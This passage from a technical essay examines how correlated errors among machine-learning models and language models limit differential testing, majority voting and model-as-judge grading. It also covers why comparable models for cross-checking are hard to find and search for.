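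Extra versions still improved reliability on average in the experiment. A majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider this quite a positive result in *Modelling software design diversity*, but warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

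### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who work independently can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee formalized this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They consider all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and define θ(x) as the share that fail on input x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

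Suppose an engineer draws two programs at random from this population. On a particular input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The first term is what independence would predict. The variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together more often than that unless every input is equally difficult.

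The classifiers in the previous section that got 20 per cent of faces and no cars wrong fit this formula. The difficulty is 0.2 for faces and 0 for cars, with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Two such classifiers are both wrong on 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, of the photographs. If one is wrong, the other is wrong with probability p + Var(θ)/p = 0.2, twice its usual error rate.

The effect can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37 per cent. When one fails, the other also fails in almost two-thirds of cases, so high accuracy does not show that programs fail independently.

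Adding programs to a majority vote helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee consider programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. Five independent programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others to the degree they assume. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong. According to *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters in a yes-or-no vote grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of inputs on which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

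Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, point out that this assumes all the programs come from the same population. Engineers can instead require teams to use different methods, and what is hard for one method may be easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

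Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of photographs of faces and cars. Classifier A misclassifies 20 per cent of the faces and no cars, while classifier B misclassifies 20 per cent of the cars and no faces. Each is wrong on 10 per cent of the photographs, but they are never both wrong, whereas independent classifiers with the same error rates would both be wrong on about 1 per cent. Comparing A's and B's outputs would therefore expose every error either one makes.

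This is the best theoretical argument for choosing comparison models that differ as much as possible, but it doesn't identify which differences matter. Measuring the difficulty of even one input requires many separately built programs, so an engineer can't measure it before paying for them.

### Measuring the overlap

With labelled data, a tester can measure how much two models overlap, but the result depends on the measure. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, which depends heavily on their accuracy. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions, independently, both are right on 81 per cent, so they agree at least that often. If each is right on only 50 per cent, that minimum falls to 25 per cent.

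Another measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, models that choose at random among the three wrong answers match a third of the time. The measure excludes agreement on correct answers, but it also leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is no use for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

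Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares where the models are wrong. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. Independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). The measure is

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. But it counts two different wrong answers as a match, although a tester would notice the difference.

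Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this with CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option o of a question x. The observed agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from these probabilities would match, averaged over the set D of questions:

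c_obs = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o).

For the agreement expected by chance, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. CAPA assumes that an independent model would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has m options,

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1),

and the score has the same form as before:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

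If the probabilities are unavailable, the tester can give each model's chosen answer a probability of 1. The table shows this method for three invented pairs of models answering four-option questions. In the last two rows, the models give the same wrong answer on 80 per cent of the questions that both get wrong.

| Accuracy of each model | Both wrong | Raw agreement | Agreement when both wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
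|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, errors independent | 1% | 81% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, errors overlap | 5% | 89% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 60%, errors overlap | 30% | 74% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The pair of models in the last row shares more errors than either of the other pairs by any reasonable count, even though it looks the most varied by raw agreement.

CAPA treats answers as random draws, so two copies of an unsure model can score well below 1 even though they share every error. All these measures except raw agreement need labels, so a tester without labels can use only raw agreement, which is the least informative.

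### How much language models overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured on a large scale how often models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options.

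| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The HELM models include members of the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families, so these results describe language models up to about late 2024.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs overlap most. For two models from different developers, their regression on HELM predicts that wrong answers will match 52 per cent of the time if both models are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points on HELM but about 7 on Hugging Face, where having the same base architecture adds another 8.

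Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for cross-referencing, which needs comparison models that are both accurate and different. It also weakens the advice to choose models from different companies, since on HELM the models' accuracy matters much more than who made them.

Part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists among the possible causes of correlated errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 per cent of questions. If a model is marked wrong on 40 per cent of questions, the faulty key explains few of its apparent errors, but if it is marked wrong on 10 per cent, the key may explain a fifth of them. When two accurate models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, researchers will count it as a shared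 error.

The chance figures are also too low, because they assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If nearly everyone who gets a question wrong picks option B, two models can give the same wrong answer without having anything in common. This matters less to a tester than to someone studying why models overlap, because a matching wrong answer hides the error from the tester whatever its cause.

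A few pairs of models agreed suspiciously often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such pairs are a reason to test a model's provenance instead of relying on the developer's name.

### Why a judge overrates weaker models

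Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, with its answers as the answer key, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A judge of this kind marks an answer right if it matches its own, so a model's score is just its raw agreement with the judge. The judge wrongly gives credit when both make the same mistake, and wrongly withholds it when the model is right and the judge is wrong. Therefore

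judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. A weaker model, with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, gets 20 of those 100 right and gives the judge's wrong answer on 60. It loses 20 marks and gains 60, so it scores 74 per cent. A stronger model, with a true accuracy of 95 per cent, gets 60 of the 100 right and gives the judge's wrong answer on 30, so it scores 92 per cent.

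A weak model's score rises when the judge shares its mistakes and marks them correct, and it loses few marks in return because it is rarely right where the judge is wrong. A strong model loses more marks this way, since it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong. The ranking may stay the same, as it does here, but the gap between the models shrinks from 25 points to 18.

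Judges that mark free-text answers from their own knowledge have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions without the answer key. They calculated CAPA separately, from the same models' multiple-choice answers. On average, the correlation between a judge's marks and its CAPA with each model was 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

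In one case, Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models in the reverse order of their scores on the multiple-choice test. It judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, to be right on 71 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B to be right on 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 41 per cent.

Kim and colleagues recommend using labelled data to correct the error rate for each pair of judge and model. This is sound advice, but it requires the labels that the judge was supposed to replace.

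### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies have looked for shared errors in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

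This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome and so are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two programs forecast by independently picking random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the questions turn out yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, almost exactly what Spiro found.

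The models may well share errors, but this correlation can't show that they do. A more useful finding from the same study is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested fifteen models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models included newer ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and older and smaller ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

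A user without labels would do better to trust the majority vote than to pick a model at random. In Manrique and colleagues' study, the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, and the average model was right on only about 75 per cent of questions. They conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for somebody who already knows which model is best, but identifying that model required labels.

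In the same results, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and all fifteen were wrong on only five. Gemini got 29 questions wrong. Comparing its answers with those of the other fourteen models would expose at least 24 of these errors, because at least one other model answered each of those 24 questions correctly.

But some models succeeded and others failed on 205 questions, so the tester would have to label about two-thirds of the test. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen questions would find about 20 of the 29 errors. Using fourteen comparison models, many of them much weaker than Gemini, therefore helps the tester very little. One or two strong models would produce fewer disagreements, though they would probably miss more errors.

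In three of the five cases where every model failed, the problem lay in the question. One question referred to a document that the models never received, another was ambiguous, and the third concerned a disputed point of doctrine.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they agree, and found that the groups reflected ability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they used raw agreement, which is high for any two accurate models, so this is weak evidence that models from one developer make different mistakes.

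Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models fail together from text that has nothing to do with the test. Their 38 models range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6. Each answered 100 open-ended prompts up to 50 times, and a compression program measured how similar the answers of each pair were. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between texts x and y is

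[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If y mostly repeats patterns from x, x and y compressed together take up little more space than x alone, and the distance is close to 0. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that comes from the texts using the same characters equally often, which they estimated by shuffling each text.

Tieman and Markou measured shared failure by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. This is close to what a tester wants to know, because comparing the models' answers misses these shared errors. Four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. A low figure can also mean that one model is bad and makes many errors that the other doesn't. They therefore adjusted for each model's error rate and for how strongly the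 other 36 models favoured each question's wrong options.

Pairs of models whose texts differed more shared fewer errors. After controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond and −0.216 on average over ten benchmarks. It was negative on all ten but clearly different from zero on only four. Even the pairs with the most different texts shared more errors than expected by chance.

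A correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in rank. That may help a tester who has no labels choose between several comparison models, but it can't establish that the chosen pair is independent. Tieman and Markou also leave open whether picking models this way would improve a vote.

### A vote with shared errors

Suppose three models sort photographs into cars and faces, each is wrong on 10 per cent, and half of those errors are common to all three. On 5 per cent of the photographs, then, all three are wrong. On the other 95 per cent, each model is wrong with probability q = 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, and these errors are independent. The majority vote is wrong with probability

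0.05 + 0.95 × [3q²(1 − q) + q³] = 0.05 + 0.0076 = 0.058.

The vote is wrong on 5.8 per cent of photographs, compared with 10 per cent for a single model and 2.8 per cent if the models' errors were independent. Adding more models of the same kind can lower the error rate only to 5 per cent, because it removes only the 0.76 percentage points that come from independent errors.

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of votes. If the errors of N models have an average correlation of ρ, their votes vary as much as those of

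N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine language models at about 2.2 votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models that estimated rough quantities, so that 30 answers were worth 1.65. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

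*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an effective size of 3.5 for its judges but warns that this doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote, or mean that 3.5 judges could replace them all. Effective size also doesn't show how many errors a comparison will expose. That depends on how often all the models give the same wrong answer, which can differ greatly between two sets of models with the same average correlation. Among the combinations the paper tested, errors were most independent and the vote was most accurate with a mixture of leading commercial models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

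### How much signal is left

The example gives some grounds for optimism about comparing models that share errors. The three models disagree on about 142 of 1,000 photographs. A tester who labels those finds 50 of model A's 100 errors, whereas labelling the same number at random would find about 14. The majority is right in about 95 per cent of the disagreements, so even without labels the tester has a good idea which model to suspect. Knight and Leveson's programs were also far from independent, yet voting removed more than nine-tenths of the failures on average.

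On the pessimistic reading, the 50 errors that all three models share matter more. A tester who fixed all the exposed errors and ran the comparison again might see almost no disagreement, and could easily conclude that the models were almost perfect. Results from Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues suggest that this problem gets worse as models improve, because the models share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

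The optimistic reading is right for a tester who wants to find faults, because each error found is real, however many are missed. But it is wrong for someone deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use, because that decision depends on the errors that comparison misses. The only way to learn about those is to label some of the photographs on which the models agree. In the example, 100 such photographs would contain about six errors.

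## Why comparable models are scarce

The advice to choose comparison models that make different errors assumes that the tester has several to choose from, and researchers disagree about how often this is true. Pei and colleagues accept that DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job, but say that several are "easily available" for most problems, because developers often design and train their own. A year later, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DLFuzz* that cross-referencing scales poorly and that similar systems are hard to find. Their tool needs only one network, because it compares the network's outputs before and after a tiny change to the image.

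Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) repeat the objection in one sentence of *CAGFuzz*. Sekhon and Fleming argue more precisely that the method works only for tasks that already have several accurate implementations, and that many tasks have few. They add that even those few may come from the same experts, who probably used the same methods or made the same errors.

Neither side counted how many tasks have comparable models. Guo and colleagues tested their tool on six of DeepXplore's networks, which recognize either digits or general photographs. Similar networks were already available for both tasks.

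### Where DeepXplore's networks came from

The origin of DeepXplore's own fifteen networks is better evidence.

| Task | Source of the three networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Trained by the researchers from published designs | 98.3 to 99.0% |
| General photographs | Downloaded ready-trained | 92.6 to 96.4% (right class among the top five) |
| Steering | Trained by the researchers from public versions of one Nvidia design | Not given as a share of right answers |
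| Malicious PDF files | Designed and trained by the researchers | 96.2 to 96.5% |
| Malicious Android apps | Trained by the researchers from published designs | 92.7 to 98.6% |

Only the three photograph networks came ready to use, and two of those came from the same research group. Pei and colleagues trained the other twelve themselves. They knew of no public neural network for detecting malicious PDF files, so they designed three that differ only in number of layers. For Android apps, another group had built 36 networks but had not released the trained parameters, so Pei and colleagues retrained three of the designs.

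On this evidence, Guo and colleagues were right about most of the tasks. Pei and colleagues could easily get only labelled training data and, usually, a published design. Their reason for optimism explains why many networks exist, but not how a tester would get one. For example, if every bank trains its own fraud detector, hundreds exist, but each bank can run only its own.

However, part of the difficulty was specific to DeepXplore. Its search uses gradients from neural networks, but a tester who only compares outputs can use any program that does the task. The online service PDFrate already detected malicious PDFs, and other researchers had reported 98.5 per cent accuracy on the same data with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. These classifiers would have been good enough for a plain comparison, and their reported error rate was less than half that of the three new networks.

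In four of Pei and colleagues' five tasks, one team trained all three networks on the same data. This also weakens their argument that the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

### What makes a model comparable

To be useful for comparison, a model must first do the same task as the model being tested, and a similar name doesn't guarantee that. A hospital that wants to test a classifier for early skin cancer may find a public model that identifies common rashes. Both models take photographs of skin, but the second has no category for cancer.

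A comparable model also has to accept the same inputs. Pei and colleagues' PDF networks take a list of 135 measurements of a file, such as its size and number of fonts, rather than the file itself. A tester can still run one of them alongside a detector that takes whole files, using real PDFs. But DeepXplore alters the measurements, so to run the other detector on the altered input, the tester would have to build a PDF with exactly those measurements.

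The tester then has to be able to compare the outputs. One driving network may output a steering angle, and another the path the car should follow for the next few seconds. To compare them, the tester has to calculate how the car would respond to the steering, and an error in that calculation would look like a disagreement between the networks.

The Android networks show why the models need similar accuracy. The best is wrong on 1.4 per cent of apps and the worst on 7.3 per cent. The task has only two answers, so exactly one of these two networks is wrong whenever they disagree. The best network is wrong in at most 1.4/(1.4 + 7.3), or about one in six, of these disagreements. The worst network is also a poor standard because it is less accurate than a program that calls every app harmless, which would be right on about 96 per cent of the dataset.

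The tester also needs permission to run the model and the means to do so. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that privacy and intellectual property concerns usually prevent testers from seeing inside proprietary models. Getting the outputs may also be a problem, because a supplier can charge for every query or forbid this use, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' photographs to another company. Even a model with public parameters may need more computing power than the tester has.

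Finally, the models have to make different errors, which conflicts with the other conditions. The easiest way to meet those conditions is to use a close relative of the model under test, such as a copy compressed to run on a phone. The copy does the same task with the same inputs and categories, it is almost as accurate, and the owner already has it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend comparing compressed models with their originals to check that compression has done no harm, and the comparison works well for that purpose. But the copy will repeat most of the original's errors, and comparing the two can't reveal the errors they share.

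A model that another company trained on other data is more likely to make different errors, but it is also more likely to use different categories, expect pictures from a different camera, or be much more or less accurate. The tester can often fix such mismatches, such as by merging categories, but each fix takes work and may hide some errors.

### Checking accuracy takes labels

Pei and colleagues could measure their networks' accuracy because every task came with a labelled test set. A tester who uses cross-referencing for lack of labels still needs labels to check whether the models are accurate enough for it. A published accuracy figure only partly solves this problem, because the developer measured it on other data.

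The circle isn't completely closed, though. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. One can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree, so their error rates e₁ and e₂ can't differ by more than the disagreement rate d:

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d.

If two models disagree on 3 per cent of inputs, the tester knows without labels that their accuracies differ by at most 3 percentage points.

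With labels for the disputed inputs, the tester can calculate the exact difference in the models' accuracy. Suppose A and B disagree on 60 of 1,000 photographs of cars and faces, and the labels show that A is right on 35 of them and B on 25. A is one percentage point more accurate on this set, whatever the right answers to the other 940 are. A tester looking for faults would label those 60 photographs anyway, so checking that the models are similarly accurate requires no extra labeling.

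But this doesn't show how accurate they are. Both could be right on about 95 per cent of the photographs, or on about 60 per cent. The bound that needs no labels is also most useful when the models rarely disagree, which happens when they share most of their errors. To find out whether both models are good, the tester has to label some of the inputs they agree on, or rely on an estimate from agreement rates.

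### What scalability can mean

Guo and colleagues don't explain what they mean by poor scalability. If they mean the computation needed to run the models, the objection is weak, because that grows only in proportion to the number of models. Pei and colleagues report that a graphics card needs about 120 milliseconds per photograph to calculate both the output and the gradient of VGG-16, one of their photograph networks. At that rate, running three such networks on 10,000 photographs would take an hour. Training VGG-16 on the same card can take seven days, so running a comparison model takes far less time than making one. On average, Guo and colleagues' single-network tool needed only about a fifth less time per generated input than DeepXplore, and for one network it needed more.

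Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare: 3 for three models, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. This number matters when a person has to examine each pair, for instance to find out whether two models have a common ancestor. But a tester interested in one model needs only the n − 1 pairs that include it, and a computer can compare stored outputs almost instantly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system that keeps every model's result on every item, so finding disagreements takes a database query instead of a new experiment.

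Adding models also increases the number of disputed inputs, which the tester has to label. If yes-or-no models each err independently on 10 per cent of inputs, three of them disagree on 27 per cent and ten disagree on 65 per cent. With ten models, the tester would have to label most of the inputs, and the comparison was meant to avoid that labelling.

The objection is strongest if it refers to the work of finding the models. A company with twenty specialised models needs twenty searches, and finding a second detector of malicious PDFs doesn't help it find a second detector of cracks in turbine blades. The company also has to repeat the work as models change. If it retrains its model and halves the error rate, last year's comparison model may no longer be accurate enough. A supplier may also replace or withdraw a comparison model. Cheaper computing does little to reduce this work, which is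 mostly reading documentation, asking for access and checking that the models do the same thing.

### The same algorithm in four libraries

Herbold and Tunkel (2022), in *Differential testing for machine learning*, measured how many apparent matches were still matches when examined closely. They chose Scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret to test libraries of classification algorithms, not trained models. Conditions were unusually favourable because all four libraries are free and documented, and the researchers could train every classifier on the same data.

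Herbold and Tunkel found six families of algorithms in all four libraries they studied, including decision trees and logistic regression, and eleven more in two or three of them. Another 47 algorithms appeared in only one library. The overlap was greatest for well-known algorithms, and they conclude that newer or specialised ones are poor candidates for comparison.

They then read the documentation to find settings that should make two implementations behave identically. The default settings never matched across all the implementations of an algorithm, and sometimes the same setting had opposite meanings. For example, many classifiers have a penalty that keeps their parameters small. Most implementations take the penalty's strength as a setting, but one classifier in Scikit-learn takes the inverse, so a larger number gives a weaker penalty. Other documentation left out essential details,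 such as what kind of decision tree one of Spark MLlib's algorithms uses. Every library had at least one decision-tree program, but the researchers could not match any two of them.

They ended up with 87 comparable pairs of classifiers, which covered only some of each library's settings. They trained each pair on half of each of four small datasets and compared the outputs on both halves, making 696 comparisons. The two classifiers put at least one item in different classes in 457 of these (65.6 per cent). The difference was statistically significant in only 67 comparisons (9.6 per cent), and chance would explain about half of those.

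Small differences are normal for the algorithms that involve random choices, but the others differed too. A linear support vector machine has an exact mathematical definition that should nearly always lead to one best solution, yet no two implementations gave the same results. Herbold and Tunkel could not work out which differences were bugs, because they would have had to know all four libraries about as well as the core developers do. They conclude that comparison is unsuitable as an automatic oracle if the tester expects equal results. Developers who know their own implementation well may still find it useful for spotting large differences.

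Herbold and Tunkel's trouble interpreting differences is less of a problem for someone testing models. Two libraries can legitimately produce slightly different classifiers from the same data, but if two classifiers disagree about a tumour, at least one of them is wrong. Matching is probably harder, though, because a tester usually can't read the documentation or change the settings of somebody else's trained model, as Herbold and Tunkel could with the libraries.

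### Crowded fields and empty ones

Compilers are the best case for differential testing because many organisations have written compilers for the same published language. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

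Few kinds of software have as many versions as seismic data processing software, which turns echoes from underground rock into pictures for oil companies. The firms that wrote it competed and kept their code secret, so by the early 1990s there were about fifteen large packages, all written in Fortran and based on much the same published mathematics. Elsewhere, scientists who need a program usually copy a colleague's, and *Jas* (2026) gives cost as one reason engineers largely abandoned N-version programming.

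Hatton and Roberts compared nine seismic data processing packages in a 1994 study, which Hatton summarizes in *The T-Experiments* (1997). The packages all processed the same recording in the same sequence of steps. Fourteen of the steps used published algorithms, so the results should have been almost identical. The packages agreed to about six significant figures after reading in the data, but to only one by the time a geologist would look at the picture. Hatton warns that a company relying on the wrong picture could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

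Unlike Herbold and Tunkel, Hatton and Roberts traced differences to faults. They reported discrepancies to the developers several times, and each time the developers found a fault and fixing it removed the discrepancy. Few testers can count on the preparation and help this took. Aligning the packages required a 46-page document that fixed every step and setting, and the firms had agreed to take part. In twenty further steps, where each firm used its own variant of a method, the packages disagreed two to seven times as much. So even with nine rival products, only part of what they did was closely comparable.

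Hatton and Roberts also found that the disagreement was not random. Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that developers of different packages make similar mistakes. That may be true, but the pattern could also mean that some parts of the data are harder to process.

For many tasks that involve text, comparable models have become much easier to find since 2018. Several companies now sell access to general-purpose assistants, which take ordinary language as input and can do thousands of tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a project that used six assistants from six providers to sort utterances into categories defined by experts. In 2018, the researchers would have had to train their own classifiers for such a specialised task. In a preliminary test on 825 utterances that experts had already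 labelled, the majority vote of three assistants was less accurate when they disagreed more, so disagreement did identify the difficult cases.

Outputs varied much more between providers than between models from the same provider. Prompting models to imitate particular experts added little variety, so using several prompts with one assistant is a poor substitute for using several assistants.

Such a comparison can be cheap. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, the researchers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the first on one item, which led them to a wrong translation they had already accepted.

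General-purpose assistants don't solve the problem for every specialised model. They are of little use for raw sensor readings from a jet engine, or for confidential records that must stay on site. They may also be much less accurate on a narrow task than a model trained for it. The owner of such a model faces much the same problem as Pei and colleagues did with PDF files.

A developer's strongest unreleased model also lacks comparable models. Many others may do the same tasks, but none does them as well. Outsiders can't run the model and have no equally good one to study instead. The developer can compare it with competitors' released models or with its own earlier ones, which were probably trained on much of the same data. If the new model is wrong on 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the best available comparison model is wrong on 10 per cent, at most one in eleven of their disagreements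 is an error by the new model. The graded scores that Gorbett and Jana propose don't avoid this difficulty, because they work only if the comparison model's probabilities are a better guide to correctness than the new model's.

Comparing a new model with weaker ones can still expose careless mistakes on easy questions, but it fails on questions that only the new model can answer. If the weaker models get such a question wrong, they will disagree with the new model when it is right, and probably also when it is wrong, unless it makes the same mistake.

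## Searching for comparable models and checking their independence

The owner of an ordinary specialised model is more likely to find comparable models than the developer of the world's strongest one, because someone else may have published a model for the same task. The first place to look is Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 models there on 28 February 2026. They removed those less than 180 days old, and those smaller than about 300 megabytes, because small entries often contain no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had at least two likes.

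### Names and descriptions

A search on Hugging Face mostly compares the searcher's words with the models' names and model cards, the pages where developers describe what a model does and how they trained it. For *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million entries. Over 30 per cent had no card, and another 28.9 per cent had an empty card or one with only the automatic template. The other 40 per cent or so had some text, but the researchers could not tell how many described the training data.

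Even a successful search can return too many models to check easily. *Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants plain-language summaries of legal documents. In September 2024, 1,950 models on Hugging Face had the tag "summarization", and the user would have had to open their cards one by one to learn whether any had been trained on legal texts. Hugging Face has since added a search that compares the meaning of a query with summaries written by a language model, according to *ModelTables* (Dong, Zhong and Miller, 2025). This helps when a card uses different words for the same task, but not when the card is empty.

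Users can also sort models by downloads or likes. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers, but they did not measure the models' accuracy. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) reports that some little-used models substantially outperform the commonly used ones, but a tester would have to evaluate the models again for each new task to find them.

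Some candidate models will not run. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) describes a collection of vision models from Hugging Face. The researchers had to exclude models with missing parameters or badly saved files, and those that needed the uploader's own code to run. For 31.4 per cent of the architectures, the name did not indicate the kind of network.

### Searching by behaviour

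ProbeLog, a method by Kahana and colleagues, finds image classifiers that recognize a given thing, such as dogs, by running every classifier on the same pictures. It does not use the classifiers' documentation.

The pictures are 4,000 photographs drawn at random from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each photograph, a classifier outputs one score per category. ProbeLog stores the scores for each category as a separate list,

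φ(f, i) = [f(x₁)[i], f(x₂)[i], …, f(xₙ)[i]],

where f(x₁)[i] is the score that model f gives to category i for the first photograph. It then subtracts the list's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that models with different scales become comparable. Suppose one model distinguishes dogs from cats and another distinguishes dogs from lions. A single description of each whole model would obscure the fact that both recognize dogs, but their two "dog" lists should look alike.

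To search, a person types "dog". CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well the word fits each of the 4,000 photographs, which gives a list of the same length. ProbeLog picks the few dozen photographs with the highest scores and measures the distance between the query's list φ and each stored list φ′ on those photographs alone:

d(φ, φ′) = √ Σⱼ (φⱼ − φ′ⱼ)².

The outputs with the smallest distances come first. Ignoring the other photographs greatly improves the results, probably because a classifier's scores are noisy for photographs that contain nothing it was trained to identify. In one test, using all 4,000 photographs reduced the share of searches with a correct first result from 43.8 to 16.9 per cent.

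The query can also be an output of a model the searcher already has, which suits a tester. Kahana and colleagues tried both kinds of query on 71 classifiers from Hugging Face and on 1,500 of their own, which they had trained to recognize various subsets of 1,000 categories.

| Query | Models searched | First result correct | A correct result in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed word | Hugging Face | 34.0% | 53.7% |
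| Typed word | Researchers' own | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Output of a researchers' model | Hugging Face | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| Output of a Hugging Face model | Researchers' own | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Output of a researchers' model | Researchers' own | 72.8% | 92.6% |

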